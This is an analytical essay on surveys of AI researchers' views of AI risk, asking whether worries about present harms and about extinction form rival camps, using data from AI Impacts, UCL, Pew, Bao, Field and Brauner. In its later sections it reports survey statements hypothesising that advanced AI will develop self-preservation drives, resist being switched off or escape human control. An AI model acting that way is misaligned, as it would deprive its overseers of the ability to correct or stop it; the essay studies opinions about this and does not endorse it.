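The same arithmetic works across questions. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 86% of those who rated the scenarios were concerned about false information. Respondents were randomly chosen to rate the scenarios, so roughly 24% or more of researchers must fit both descriptions. Most of those who consider extinction a real possibility are therefore worried about misinformation too, and don't fit the image of rivals who each dismiss the other side's subject. But misinformation is an easy test because nearly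 everybody worries about it. Bias would be a harder one, though we can learn little from the minimum overlap when fewer people are concerned about a scenario.

A proper test requires each person's answers, which Grace and colleagues have made public in anonymised form for the 2023 wave. Nearly everyone in that wave estimated the probability of an extremely bad outcome, including the 1,345 who rated the scenarios, but the survey paper doesn't report how the two sets of answers relate. In December 2024, AI Impacts released open-source code with a reanalysis of the 2023 wave.

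An analyst could correlate the probability each respondent gave to an extremely bad outcome with their concern about bias, to see whether people who worry more about one worry less about the other. With 1,345 people, even a correlation as weak as 0.1 would be distinguishable from chance. The result would still depend on how respondents read the ambiguous word "concern", but it would be better evidence about the supposed division than any of the percentages.

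### Important problems and what to work on

Two parts of the survey come closer to measuring priorities. The first opens by summarizing an argument by Stuart Russell, one of Etzioni's opponents in the 2016 dispute. Russell worries that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A system that is very good at pursuing a badly stated goal could do great damage. Making AI pursue what people really want is the core of what researchers call the alignment problem.

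In 2023, 41% of respondents called this a very important problem, and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field. Most (57%) thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today. The 2022 answers followed the same pattern.

These respondents hold the belief but don't give the problem the priority that supposedly goes with it. Some may think that nobody can make progress on it until more advanced systems exist. Others may consider it important, but no more so than the problem they already work on. Neither group fits the long-term camp, which wants work on the problem to start early, or the caricature of the near-term camp as people who consider it a distraction.

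The second question is about AI safety research, which Grace and colleagues define as research that mainly aims to minimise AI's risks rather than improve its capabilities. In 2023, 70% of respondents thought society should give it more priority than it does now. This is compatible with the answers about Russell's problem, because respondents were comparing with the present level of effort and because safety research covers much more than alignment. The examples in the question included work on making AI systems easier to interpret and policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits, as well as work on long-term existential risks.

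Grace and colleagues tested a change to this definition by showing half of the respondents an extra example, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models so that decisions are fair. The near-term camp would recognise that as its own work. If many researchers thought of safety as the other camp's project, the extra example might have won some of them over or put others off, but it made no detectable difference. Adding one example to a list is a weak test, and gains and losses could have cancelled out. Still, the 70% measures support for a broad programme that includes subjects from both camps, so it can't be used to count the long-term camp.

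Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who wanted more safety research rose from 49% to 68%, while the forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Something other than a belief that advanced AI was close must have caused the increase, unless the two samples differed in ways that nobody noticed.

Researchers who give high estimates of danger do not all prefer slower AI progress. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the sample, 34% chose slower progress, 34% faster and 29% the current speed. Since 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, at least 17% of researchers seem to have given that estimate without preferring a slowdown. They may expect faster progress to bring benefits or protection soon enough to outweigh the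 danger.

### The dispute over extinction probabilities

When the preprint of the 2023 results appeared in January 2024, headlines around the world reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a common complaint about the number in its title. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered critics in *FAQ* (2025), a long post on methodology.

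The most obvious criticism of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) is that only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calculated in a comment on the survey how much this could matter. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, the true share who see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar would be about 20%, rather than the survey's 40%.

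A self-selected group can answer very differently from AI researchers. More than two years after the 2023 survey, the organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the survey's general extinction question. The mean answer before the event began was 50.5%, about three times the figure for AI researchers.

Grace took several steps to avoid such a result. Her team wrote to every author it could find and offered $50 for completing a survey that took about 16 minutes. The team described the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Half the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

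Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. At most, the subject had come up in conversation a few times. These people are very unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about extinction, yet their median was also 5%. This is a good defence of the median as a description of the field, but a probability from someone who has barely considered the matter is little more than a first impression. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%, though they may have done so because they were already worried.

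In the December 2024 wave, Grace gave people who declined the invitation a link to say why. Only 12 did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. They mentioned advocacy for slowing AI down, and attention going to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace thinks it unlikely that as many as 10% of non-respondents have motives like these, and says the results would differ little if they did.

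The arithmetic supports her. Suppose that 10% of the non-respondents in 2023 refused on principle, that all of them would have put the probability of extinction below 10%, and that everyone else resembled the people who replied. The share of researchers who put it at 10% or more would then fall only from 47% to 43%. But the same refusals could be a serious problem for anyone using the survey to look for camps, because the missing researchers, about 8% of the field, might be the most committed members of the near-term camp.

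The survey also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies. These companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its sample, and in 2023 people in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The academics and industry researchers who did reply gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%, but the few who build the most advanced systems may think differently. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from such companies and from universities in August and September 2025, and found the academics more sceptical that self-improving AI would lead to explosive growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys of this kind may also over-represent researchers with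 high hopes for their field, which could bias the results towards optimism.

Other critics question what respondents mean by "5%". People with little practice estimating small probabilities may write 5% for something they consider almost impossible. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) with college graduates. When participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X", their estimates of extinction from AI were nearly a million times lower.

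Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave much higher figures, and it would be strange if an answer of 50% were meant to be tiny. She adds that researchers have observed the effect only once, and that it isn't clear which of the two answers is closer to what people believe. But if nobody knows which format brings out people's real beliefs, the 5% is as doubtful as the one in a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers than most people, but a change in wording doubled their estimate of the time until HLMI.

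Grace concedes that her questions about extinction also cover permanent and severe disempowerment, and that she doesn't know how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and in her experience AI researchers more often express concern about those. A headline about AI wiping out humanity may therefore describe something that many respondents didn't have in mind. This matters less for the extremity dimension, since a permanent loss of power over the future is extreme by any standard. But a researcher who fears that a few companies or governments will use AI to take lasting control could give the same 10% as one who fears a machine takeover, and the first has much in common with the near-term camp.

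Some critics object to these surveys altogether, because nobody has a sound technical basis for such forecasts. Grace agrees that the numbers are unreliable but argues that they are still informative, since people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and since any AI policy rests on a guess about the future, whether or not someone writes it down. Her first argument holds even if every estimate is badly wrong, because it depends only on many researchers refusing to call the risk negligible.

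These forecasts don't measure how much the risk occupies researchers who haven't just been asked about it. In 2025 O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published a survey about 50% larger than AI Impacts' 2023 wave. Grace considers its methods weaker, mainly because only 4% of those invited replied and the team didn't explain how it chose whom to invite. In response to an open question about AI, only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry. The two surveys' results are compatible, because a researcher can think that extinction has a 10% chance and still name something else as their main worry.

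## Surveys that ask AI researchers what worries them

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) sorts the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. Malicious use came first, with 10.6% of the answers. Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%, and the team wrote in its summary that "only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks". In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey wave, about half of the researchers gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance. The same people could easily have given both answers, because the UCL survey asked only for their greatest worry.

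### Whom the team asked and how it sorted the answers

The team identified 165,226 researchers whose papers were posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories of a large preprint archive. It emailed 99,516 of them, picked at random, and offered no payment. About 7,600 people started the survey, and the team analysed the answers of 4,260. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the share who started. Grace gives 4%, which matches the share whose answers the team analysed. In 2025, Grace also found it unclear how the team had chosen whom to invite, but the 2026 paper explains this.

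The sample is broader than AI Impacts' because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects. Respondents worked in 92 countries; 77% were at universities or research organisations, and 81% were men. The survey was only in English, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply.

The team first tried to group the written answers with software, but found the results unhelpful and read every answer instead. Each answer could go into as many as three categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes doing most of this work and acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement. The published percentages add up to about 137%, so many answers must have gone into more than one category.

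| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

### What the 3% leaves out

The last five categories in the table could all include worries about much more advanced AI. Their combined share could range from 4%, if every answer in the four smaller categories is also in "alignment and control", to 12%, if no answer is in more than one category.

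The true figure is probably nearer the top of that range. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them, so few answers mentioned more than one. A similar overlap would reduce the 12% to about 11%. The true figure could be lower, because someone who fears extinction may well mention loss of control in the same answer.

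Some of these answers may also not be about advanced AI. The team's example of an alignment worry is people using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it is aligned with our interests, which could happen in a hospital or a court today. Karanam says the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about control or alignment, but still considers such fears a small part of the picture. That seems right. About one answer in nine is a fairer estimate than one in thirty, but still a small minority.

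But bias, the near-term camp's best-known subject, did only slightly better by the same measure. It got 4.5% of the answers, or about 167 people, compared with 126 for existential risk. This doesn't show that the other 95% of AI researchers are indifferent to biased algorithms.

Bias, misinformation, jobs and privacy, the subjects that usually define the near-term camp, account for at most 24.4% of the answers. Adding the full 12% for advanced AI still leaves at least 63% about something else. Many of these researchers worried that people would misuse AI, that the public doesn't understand it, that companies oversell it or that it makes too many mistakes. The near-term camp could reasonably claim some of the other categories, such as inequality (3.8%) and the concentration of power (3.9%), but more than half of the answers would still fall outside both camps' usual subjects.

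The two largest categories are also the vaguest. Karanam notes that few respondents who wrote about misuse described a particular use. One wrote only that AI is a powerful tool that could be misused "in the wrong hands", which might mean a faked video or an engineered virus. Another, in the malicious-use category, named armed forces and profit-hungry corporations and said that superintelligent AI going rogue was not the worry. O'Donovan and colleagues take the answers as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology, in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's sense. That interpretation fits the second respondent well, but we can't tell whether it fits the first. The categories record what respondents worry about, but not how advanced the AI is or how distant, certain or extreme the harm would be, so we can't use them to place anyone on Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions.

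### Why a 10% risk may not be the top worry

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, and is certain that AI is already spreading false information. She writes "10%" when a survey asks for the probability of extinction, but "fake news" when it asks for the one thing that most worries her, perhaps because she saw some that morning. Both answers are honest, but the first question measures how likely she thinks an event is, while the second records what comes to mind first.

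At most 12% of the answers in the UCL survey were about advanced AI, while 51% of respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave the high probability. If the two surveys describe the same population, at least 39% of researchers would give that probability but name a different worry. That is about three-quarters of everyone who would give it.

Answers to UCL's other questions confirm that people can care about an issue without naming it as their main worry, so a small share naming it is poor evidence that everyone else dismisses it. More than 65% of respondents said AI companies should either get permission before training on people's text and images or let them opt out, but only 1.1% named training data as their main worry. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% selected misinformation from a list of possible harms. Only 8.8% had written it in answer to the open question.

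But the low figure for existential risk needs explaining. A 10% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives, far more than any other worry in the table could plausibly cause. A researcher who fully believed that number and weighed harms by multiplying probability by size ought to name extinction. Most evidently don't think this way, perhaps because they consider the danger too distant to worry about, or because they have too little confidence in the number for it to affect what they feel.

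The team asked researchers what worries them, and worry is not quite the same as priority either, so the phrase "prioritise existential risks" goes further than the question. Someone may work full time on preventing extinction but worry more about losing their job.

In its October 2026 poll, Cybernews asked the same people both kinds of question, though only 103 took part. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. Asked for the biggest risk of the next ten years, 20.4% chose misaligned AI, 37.9% human misuse, and 28.2% structural effects such as the concentration of power, according to Playtech. So at least about half of those who gave a catastrophe a 10% chance or more named something other than misalignment as the biggest risk of the next ten years.

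The comparison between UCL and AI Impacts suggests this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Cybernews gave biological weapons as an example of misuse, so some respondents may have chosen misuse because they expected it to cause the catastrophe. The two questions also covered different periods.

In the same poll, about 39% of respondents wanted to slow work on the most advanced systems and another 16% wanted a temporary halt. Since only a fifth named misalignment as the biggest risk, at least a third wanted a slowdown or a halt but worried more about another risk. Support for slowing AI down would therefore be a bad way to identify the long-term camp, at least in this small group.

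### Whether belief in AGI crowds out other worries

The UCL team asked respondents whether they agreed that AGI is inevitable, without defining AGI. Fifty-one percent agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The team then compared the main worries of those who agreed and those who disagreed.

| Main worry | Think AGI is inevitable | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
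| Privacy | 5% | 2% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |

Researchers who expect AGI named both existential risk and privacy more often than other researchers did, and named hype less often. If worry about advanced AI displaced worry about present harms, they should have named privacy less often, especially since the team had asked for only one concern, so an answer about extinction would usually replace an answer about something else. People who think AI will become very powerful seem to see more ways for it to do harm, while people who doubt this are more annoyed by exaggeration. This looks more like a range from less to more worry about AI than a competition between two sets of concerns.

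Privacy is only one near-term harm, and O'Donovan and colleagues mention no significant difference for bias, misinformation or jobs. The answers about hype may also reflect some rivalry. One respondent complained that people either oversell AI or see it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Researchers who gave answers like this may have had the long-term camp in mind.

Chance is unlikely to explain the privacy result. The team could have tested all 51 categories against five characteristics of the respondents, such as gender and employer. Even if no real differences existed, about 13 of those 255 comparisons would pass the usual 5% test for significance. But the team reports that a gap as large as the one for privacy would arise by chance about once in 50,000 tries. A rough recalculation from the rounded percentages gives about once in 5,000, which is still rare enough to support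 the same conclusion. The gap could, however, reflect another characteristic, such as where researchers studied. In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers who had studied in Asia expected advanced AI sooner than others did. If they also worry more about privacy, the gap might have nothing to do with belief in AGI.

Believing that AGI is inevitable is a poor predictor of fearing it. If those who answered the open question were split over AGI like the whole sample, existential risk or alignment was named by about 95 people who thought AGI inevitable and 9 who disagreed. That would mean roughly nine in ten of the people who named these risks believed AGI was inevitable, compared with 68% of everyone who took a side, but 95% of the believers named something else. A continuum of views would produce this pattern.

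Believers in AGI were also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. They may not be the same people who named existential risk, since so few believers did. Still, defining the long-term camp by belief in AGI would include many people who want the opposite of what that camp usually recommends.

Comparing optimists with pessimists would test more directly whether some researchers worry more about everything. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team's first report, lists differences between the two groups among its findings, but the later paper doesn't break down the written worries this way. It would be better still to use each person's full set of answers, as Luye Bao and colleagues did in another survey of AI scientists.

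### AGI as a belief and as a priority

Researchers who call AGI inevitable may still disagree about when it will arrive or how anyone will build it. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of AI research, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A panel of 24 researchers worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and received answers from 475 others (AIhub, 2025). About a fifth of the respondents were students and two-thirds were academics (AAAI, 2025).

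If UCL's respondents shared that view, at least 27% of researchers would think both that AGI is inevitable and that present methods won't lead to it. The capabilities dimension would then divide a single researcher's views. She might think research on today's systems reveals little about AGI and still want people to start preparing for it now, or she might prefer to wait until someone finds the right method.

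The association also asked respondents to choose between two goals, and 77% preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. The result helps measure enthusiasm for building AGI, but it can't separate researchers worried about near-term risks from those worried about long-term ones. Someone who studies biased hiring software and someone who studies loss of control would probably both choose the balance of risks and benefits.

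An older survey is more informative about priorities. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. It ran in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT made that work famous. Grace and colleagues note that the 327 respondents came from a target population of 6,323. About 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 58% agreed that understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for their field.

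At least 22% therefore wanted their field to prioritize AGI but didn't agree that such a catastrophe was plausible. They may have been thinking of AGI's benefits, or of risks less severe than nuclear war. By contrast, AI Impacts' respondents often accepted that advanced AI poses an important problem but didn't want to put it first.

The 36% doesn't measure the size of the long-term camp either. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, an online summary of the results, notes that respondents interpreted the catastrophe question in very different ways. Some were thinking of AI systems that fail under unfamiliar conditions and trigger a weapons launch, which would not require anything like AGI.

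Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their peers would agree with each statement. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents had guessed 47%. Researchers who overestimate support for an extreme view by this much may also overestimate how many people belong to each camp. The survey didn't test that, and the error could be specific to a year when scaling was the most discussed topic in the field.

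### Differences by harm, gender and employer

More AI experts worry about some present-day harms than about others. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 1,013 experts in the United States, conducted from 14 August to 31 October 2024. Pew recruited them from the authors and presenters at 21 conferences, which covered policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research. Of these experts, 70% were very or extremely concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI and 55% about biased decisions, but only 25% about job losses.

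At least 30% must therefore have been highly concerned about bias but not about jobs. At most a quarter can have been highly concerned about all three harms, though commentators usually list them together as the near-term camp's agenda. Pew's summary of the results includes no question about extinction or loss of control, so we can't tell from it whether the experts who worried most about bias worried less about those risks.

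In Pew's sample, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of women. In the UCL survey, 8% of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4% of men. In the 2022 language survey, 46% of women thought an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible, ten percentage points more than respondents as a whole.

Together, these results suggest that women in the field worry more than men about both bias and catastrophe, which would count against the idea that the two concerns compete. But the results come from three different groups of people, and the 2023 wave of AI Impacts' survey doesn't fit the pattern. Grace reports that women in that wave expected less extreme outcomes than men did, both good and bad. Women were also only about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to respond to it. Women's greater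 concern about bias may be real, while their greater concern about catastrophe may be specific to one field in one year.

The worries researchers name differ only modestly by employer. In the UCL survey, researchers at companies named hype more often than those elsewhere (7% against 4%) and jobs slightly more often (9% against 7%). Almost none of them named environmental harm, against 2% of those at universities and research organisations. Karanam reports that about the same share named existential risk in industry and academia. In Pew Research Center's data, the clearest difference is in trust. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, against 39% of those who worked for companies.

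## Studies that sort experts by their pattern of views

Three studies come closer to linking each person's answers across questions. Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, sorted AI scientists into groups by the harms and benefits they expected. Field looked for beliefs about advanced AI that occur together. A team at RWTH Aachen University in Germany asked academics to rate 71 things that AI might do.

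### Five groups of AI scientists

Bao emailed 29,655 researchers at American institutions who had published work related to AI between 2010 and 2020. The survey ran in March and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and offered no payment. About 8% responded, and 2,352 people completed at least four-fifths of the questions. Bao then excluded people in the arts and humanities and people who said their work had nothing to do with AI, leaving 2,199.

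Respondents rated how likely AI was to have ten consequences, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). Five were risks, listed here with their average ratings:

- give some people too much power: 5.2
- displace workers by automating their jobs: 5.0
- threaten personal liberties: 4.6
- worsen societal inequalities: 4.5
- change what it means to be human: 3.8

The five benefits were a stronger US economy, better national security, better health, help against terrorism and less bias in human decisions.

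No item mentioned AGI, loss of control or extinction, so the study could not have found a division between near-term and long-term camps, whatever the respondents believed. Bao dropped the most speculative risk, changing what it means to be human, and the item about reducing bias because the answers didn't fit cleanly with either the risks or the benefits. The remaining eight items can show whether people who expect one present-day harm expect the others, and whether people who expect harm also expect benefits.

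### How the method finds groups

Bao used latent class analysis, a relative of latent profile analysis for answers that fall into categories. It takes three steps:

1. Simplify the answers. Bao reduced the seven points to three categories, roughly "unlikely", "somewhat likely" and "likely".
2. Assume a number of hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer, and start from a guess at those probabilities.
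3. Calculate how likely each respondent is to belong to each group, use the results to improve the guess, and repeat until the numbers settle.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size. In the first, 80% call job losses likely and 80% call greater inequality likely. In the second, both figures are 20%. Someone who calls both likely has a 94% chance of belonging to the first group, because 64% of that group gives this pair of answers, compared with 4% of the second. Someone who calls only one of them likely has a 50% chance of belonging to each group. The model counts that person as half a member of each, so an analyst who reports only the groups' sizes hides the uncertainty.

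The method assumes that answers are unrelated within each group. In the example, a member of the first group who expects job losses is no more likely than other members to expect inequality. Differences between groups therefore have to account for all correlation in the data, so the method tends to divide experts into separate groups even when their levels of worry vary continuously.

Bao chose five groups using the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that balances fit against complexity. With eight questions and three possible answers to each, every extra group adds 17 numbers to estimate, so a new group has to improve the fit a good deal to be included, but it doesn't have to be clearly separate from the others. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), which sorts PhD researchers by how comfortable they are with AI in five research tasks, uses a stricter criterion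 that also accounts for how distinct the groups are.

### Risks and benefits vary separately

| Group | Share of scientists | Risks | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 41% | high | high |
| Supportive | 23% | low to medium | high |
| Sceptical | 21% | high | low to medium |
| Ambiguous | 9% | medium | medium |
| Indifferent | 6% | low to medium | low to medium |

"Sceptical" here means doubtful about AI, not doubtful about its dangers. The largest group resembles the worried optimists in AI Impacts' 2023 wave.

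The group sizes are close to what we would see if scientists' views on risks and benefits were unrelated. In the table, the groups that expect high benefits add up to 64% of scientists, and those that expect high risks add up to 62%. If the two views were independent, about 40% of scientists would expect both, close to the 41% in the ambivalent group. This calculation is crude because it treats everyone in a group as alike, but Bao's regression analysis supports this result. On its own, a scientist's view of the benefits accounted for less than 1% of the variation in perceived risk.

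The five groups may therefore be parts of a continuous range of opinion rather than distinct kinds of scientist. Either way, the results are evidence against a simple split between enthusiasts and worriers.

Scientists who expected AI to take jobs also tended to expect it to worsen inequality and threaten liberties. Bao reports a reliability of 0.77 for the four-item risk scale, which implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between pairs of risks. This suggests that the near-term camp's usual subjects are more than an arbitrary list, though some people give high ratings to any risk, which would also raise the correlation.

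Answers to two other questions follow the same pattern. Bao asked respondents how concerned they were, on a five-point scale, that AI would worsen racial discrimination. The average was 3.89 in the sceptical group, 3.29 in the ambivalent group and 2.37 in the supportive group. Respondents also rated how far they agreed that advancing AI quickly is more important than protecting society from its "unknown risks". The sceptical group disagreed most (an average of 1.83 out of 5), followed by the ambivalent group (2.29) and the supportive group (2.70).

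So the scientists most concerned about discrimination, a well-documented harm, were also the least willing to accept risks that nobody yet understands. If attention to well-established harms reduced attention to uncertain ones, these scientists should have been the most willing. The result is only suggestive, because "unknown risks" could include unforeseen forms of discrimination, but it is the closest Bao's survey comes to addressing the certainty dimension.

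The sceptical group was also the most left-wing on social and economic issues, and it followed political news more closely than the supportive group. Political views may partly explain why concerns about inequality, liberty and jobs occur together. They can't explain much, since all the characteristics in Bao's model, including politics, age, gender, news habits and academic field, together accounted for only about 10% of the variation in perceived risk.

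### Tools and agents

Field's survey covers the subject that Bao's leaves out. It probably ran in the second half of 2024, since one of the texts he gave respondents had come out that June. Most of the people he invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also invited about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from his own fellowship. Of his 111 respondents, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

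Respondents rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In one of Field's two world views, AI is a controllable tool. People who thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. In the other world view, AI is an uncontrollable agent. People who thought that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

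| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
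| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The last three columns show average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5. The figure in the bottom row is 78% in Field's summary but 77% in the detailed results.

Field bases his statement that experts "cluster into two viewpoints" on a grouping of beliefs, not people. He didn't count how many respondents held each set of beliefs, and many must have mixed them. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks overstated, at least 20% agreed with both statements. That is nearly half of those who called the risks overstated. It is reasonable to hold both views, because a danger can deserve attention even if other people exaggerate it.

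Respondents' beliefs about risk also didn't always match their priorities. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, so at least 26% thought that people overstate catastrophic risks but didn't agree with this criticism of safety work. Of the three professions, industry respondents were the most inclined to call the risks overstated and the least inclined to criticize safety work.

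The safety researchers differ most from the others, but there were probably only seven of them, since their averages on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh. Seven people with extreme views can noticeably affect correlations in a sample this small. Even if everyone else's answers were unrelated, these seven would produce a correlation of about 0.13 between calling the risks overstated and trusting the off switch, which is about half the 0.25 that Field required to link two beliefs.

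Field says that people with the second outlook focus more on future risks than on current ones, which would match the usual description of the long-term camp. But none of his nine statements concerns bias, privacy, jobs or any other present harm, so the responses don't show how much the people who see AI as a controllable tool worry about those subjects. One of them, or someone with similar views, wrote in a comment box that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

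### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation. A system trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess would both fail if someone switched them off.

Field writes in his summary that only 21% of the experts had heard of this idea, but his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. He suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

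The link between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and calling the risks overstated is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation. Among people who knew the term well, 29% thought that future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest. Only about 23 people knew the term well, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

A larger gap appeared for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the 26 people who knew this term well, 15% (about four) thought that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, against 41% of the others. The seven safety researchers almost certainly knew the term, and their average of 1.29 means that none of them can have agreed with the statement. Leaving them out would raise the 15% to about 21%. The gap would still be in the direction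 Field expects, though the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers, almost by definition, learned the field's vocabulary after choosing to work in it or while deciding whether to. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard audience's average estimate rose by only about six percentage points after the event, far less than the initial gap between the audience's estimate and that of AI researchers. But the audience weren't AI experts, and their worry may have come from earlier reading.

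In an experiment, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, then asked them to rate the nine statements again. Three were warnings, one each by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings and the article drew similar responses.

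If unfamiliarity were the main reason for low concern, the warnings should have had more effect. This was a weak test, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 for each text. But Field interprets the small changes as a sign of firm world views, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the doubters haven't heard the arguments.

Some respondents also accepted something like instrumental convergence without knowing the term. About 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Since 63% were unfamiliar with the term, at least 14% of respondents were unfamiliar with it but agreed with the statement.

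Familiarity and concern probably reinforce each other, and Field's data can't show which usually comes first. To find out, someone would have to randomly assign researchers to a longer course of reading and ask for their views again months later.

### Seventy-one scenarios

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked about present-day harms and catastrophes in the same questionnaire (*Misalignments in AI Perception*, December 2024). They invited about 450 academic experts, partly through their own contacts. Of the 119 whose answers they used, 77 lived in Germany. Half had worked on AI for five years or less, and 11 said they had only basic knowledge of it.

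Each expert rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios out of 71, so about 25 people rated each one. For each scenario, they judged how likely it was to happen within ten years, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. Brauner and colleagues converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100 to +100. They also asked about the risk to society, but dropped that question because the answers were so similar to those about personal risk.

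| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood | Risk | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 90.5 | 77.8 | −92.1 |
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | 87.4 | −34.5 | 59.8 |
| improves our health | 69.3 | −18.7 | 56.0 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 66.7 | 62.3 | −59.4 |
| destroys many jobs | 56.5 | 46.4 | 2.9 |
| divides society | 43.8 | 58.3 | −78.1 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | 43.9 | −50.8 |
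| considers humans as a threat | −46.7 | 23.3 | −78.3 |
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | 30.7 | −80.8 |

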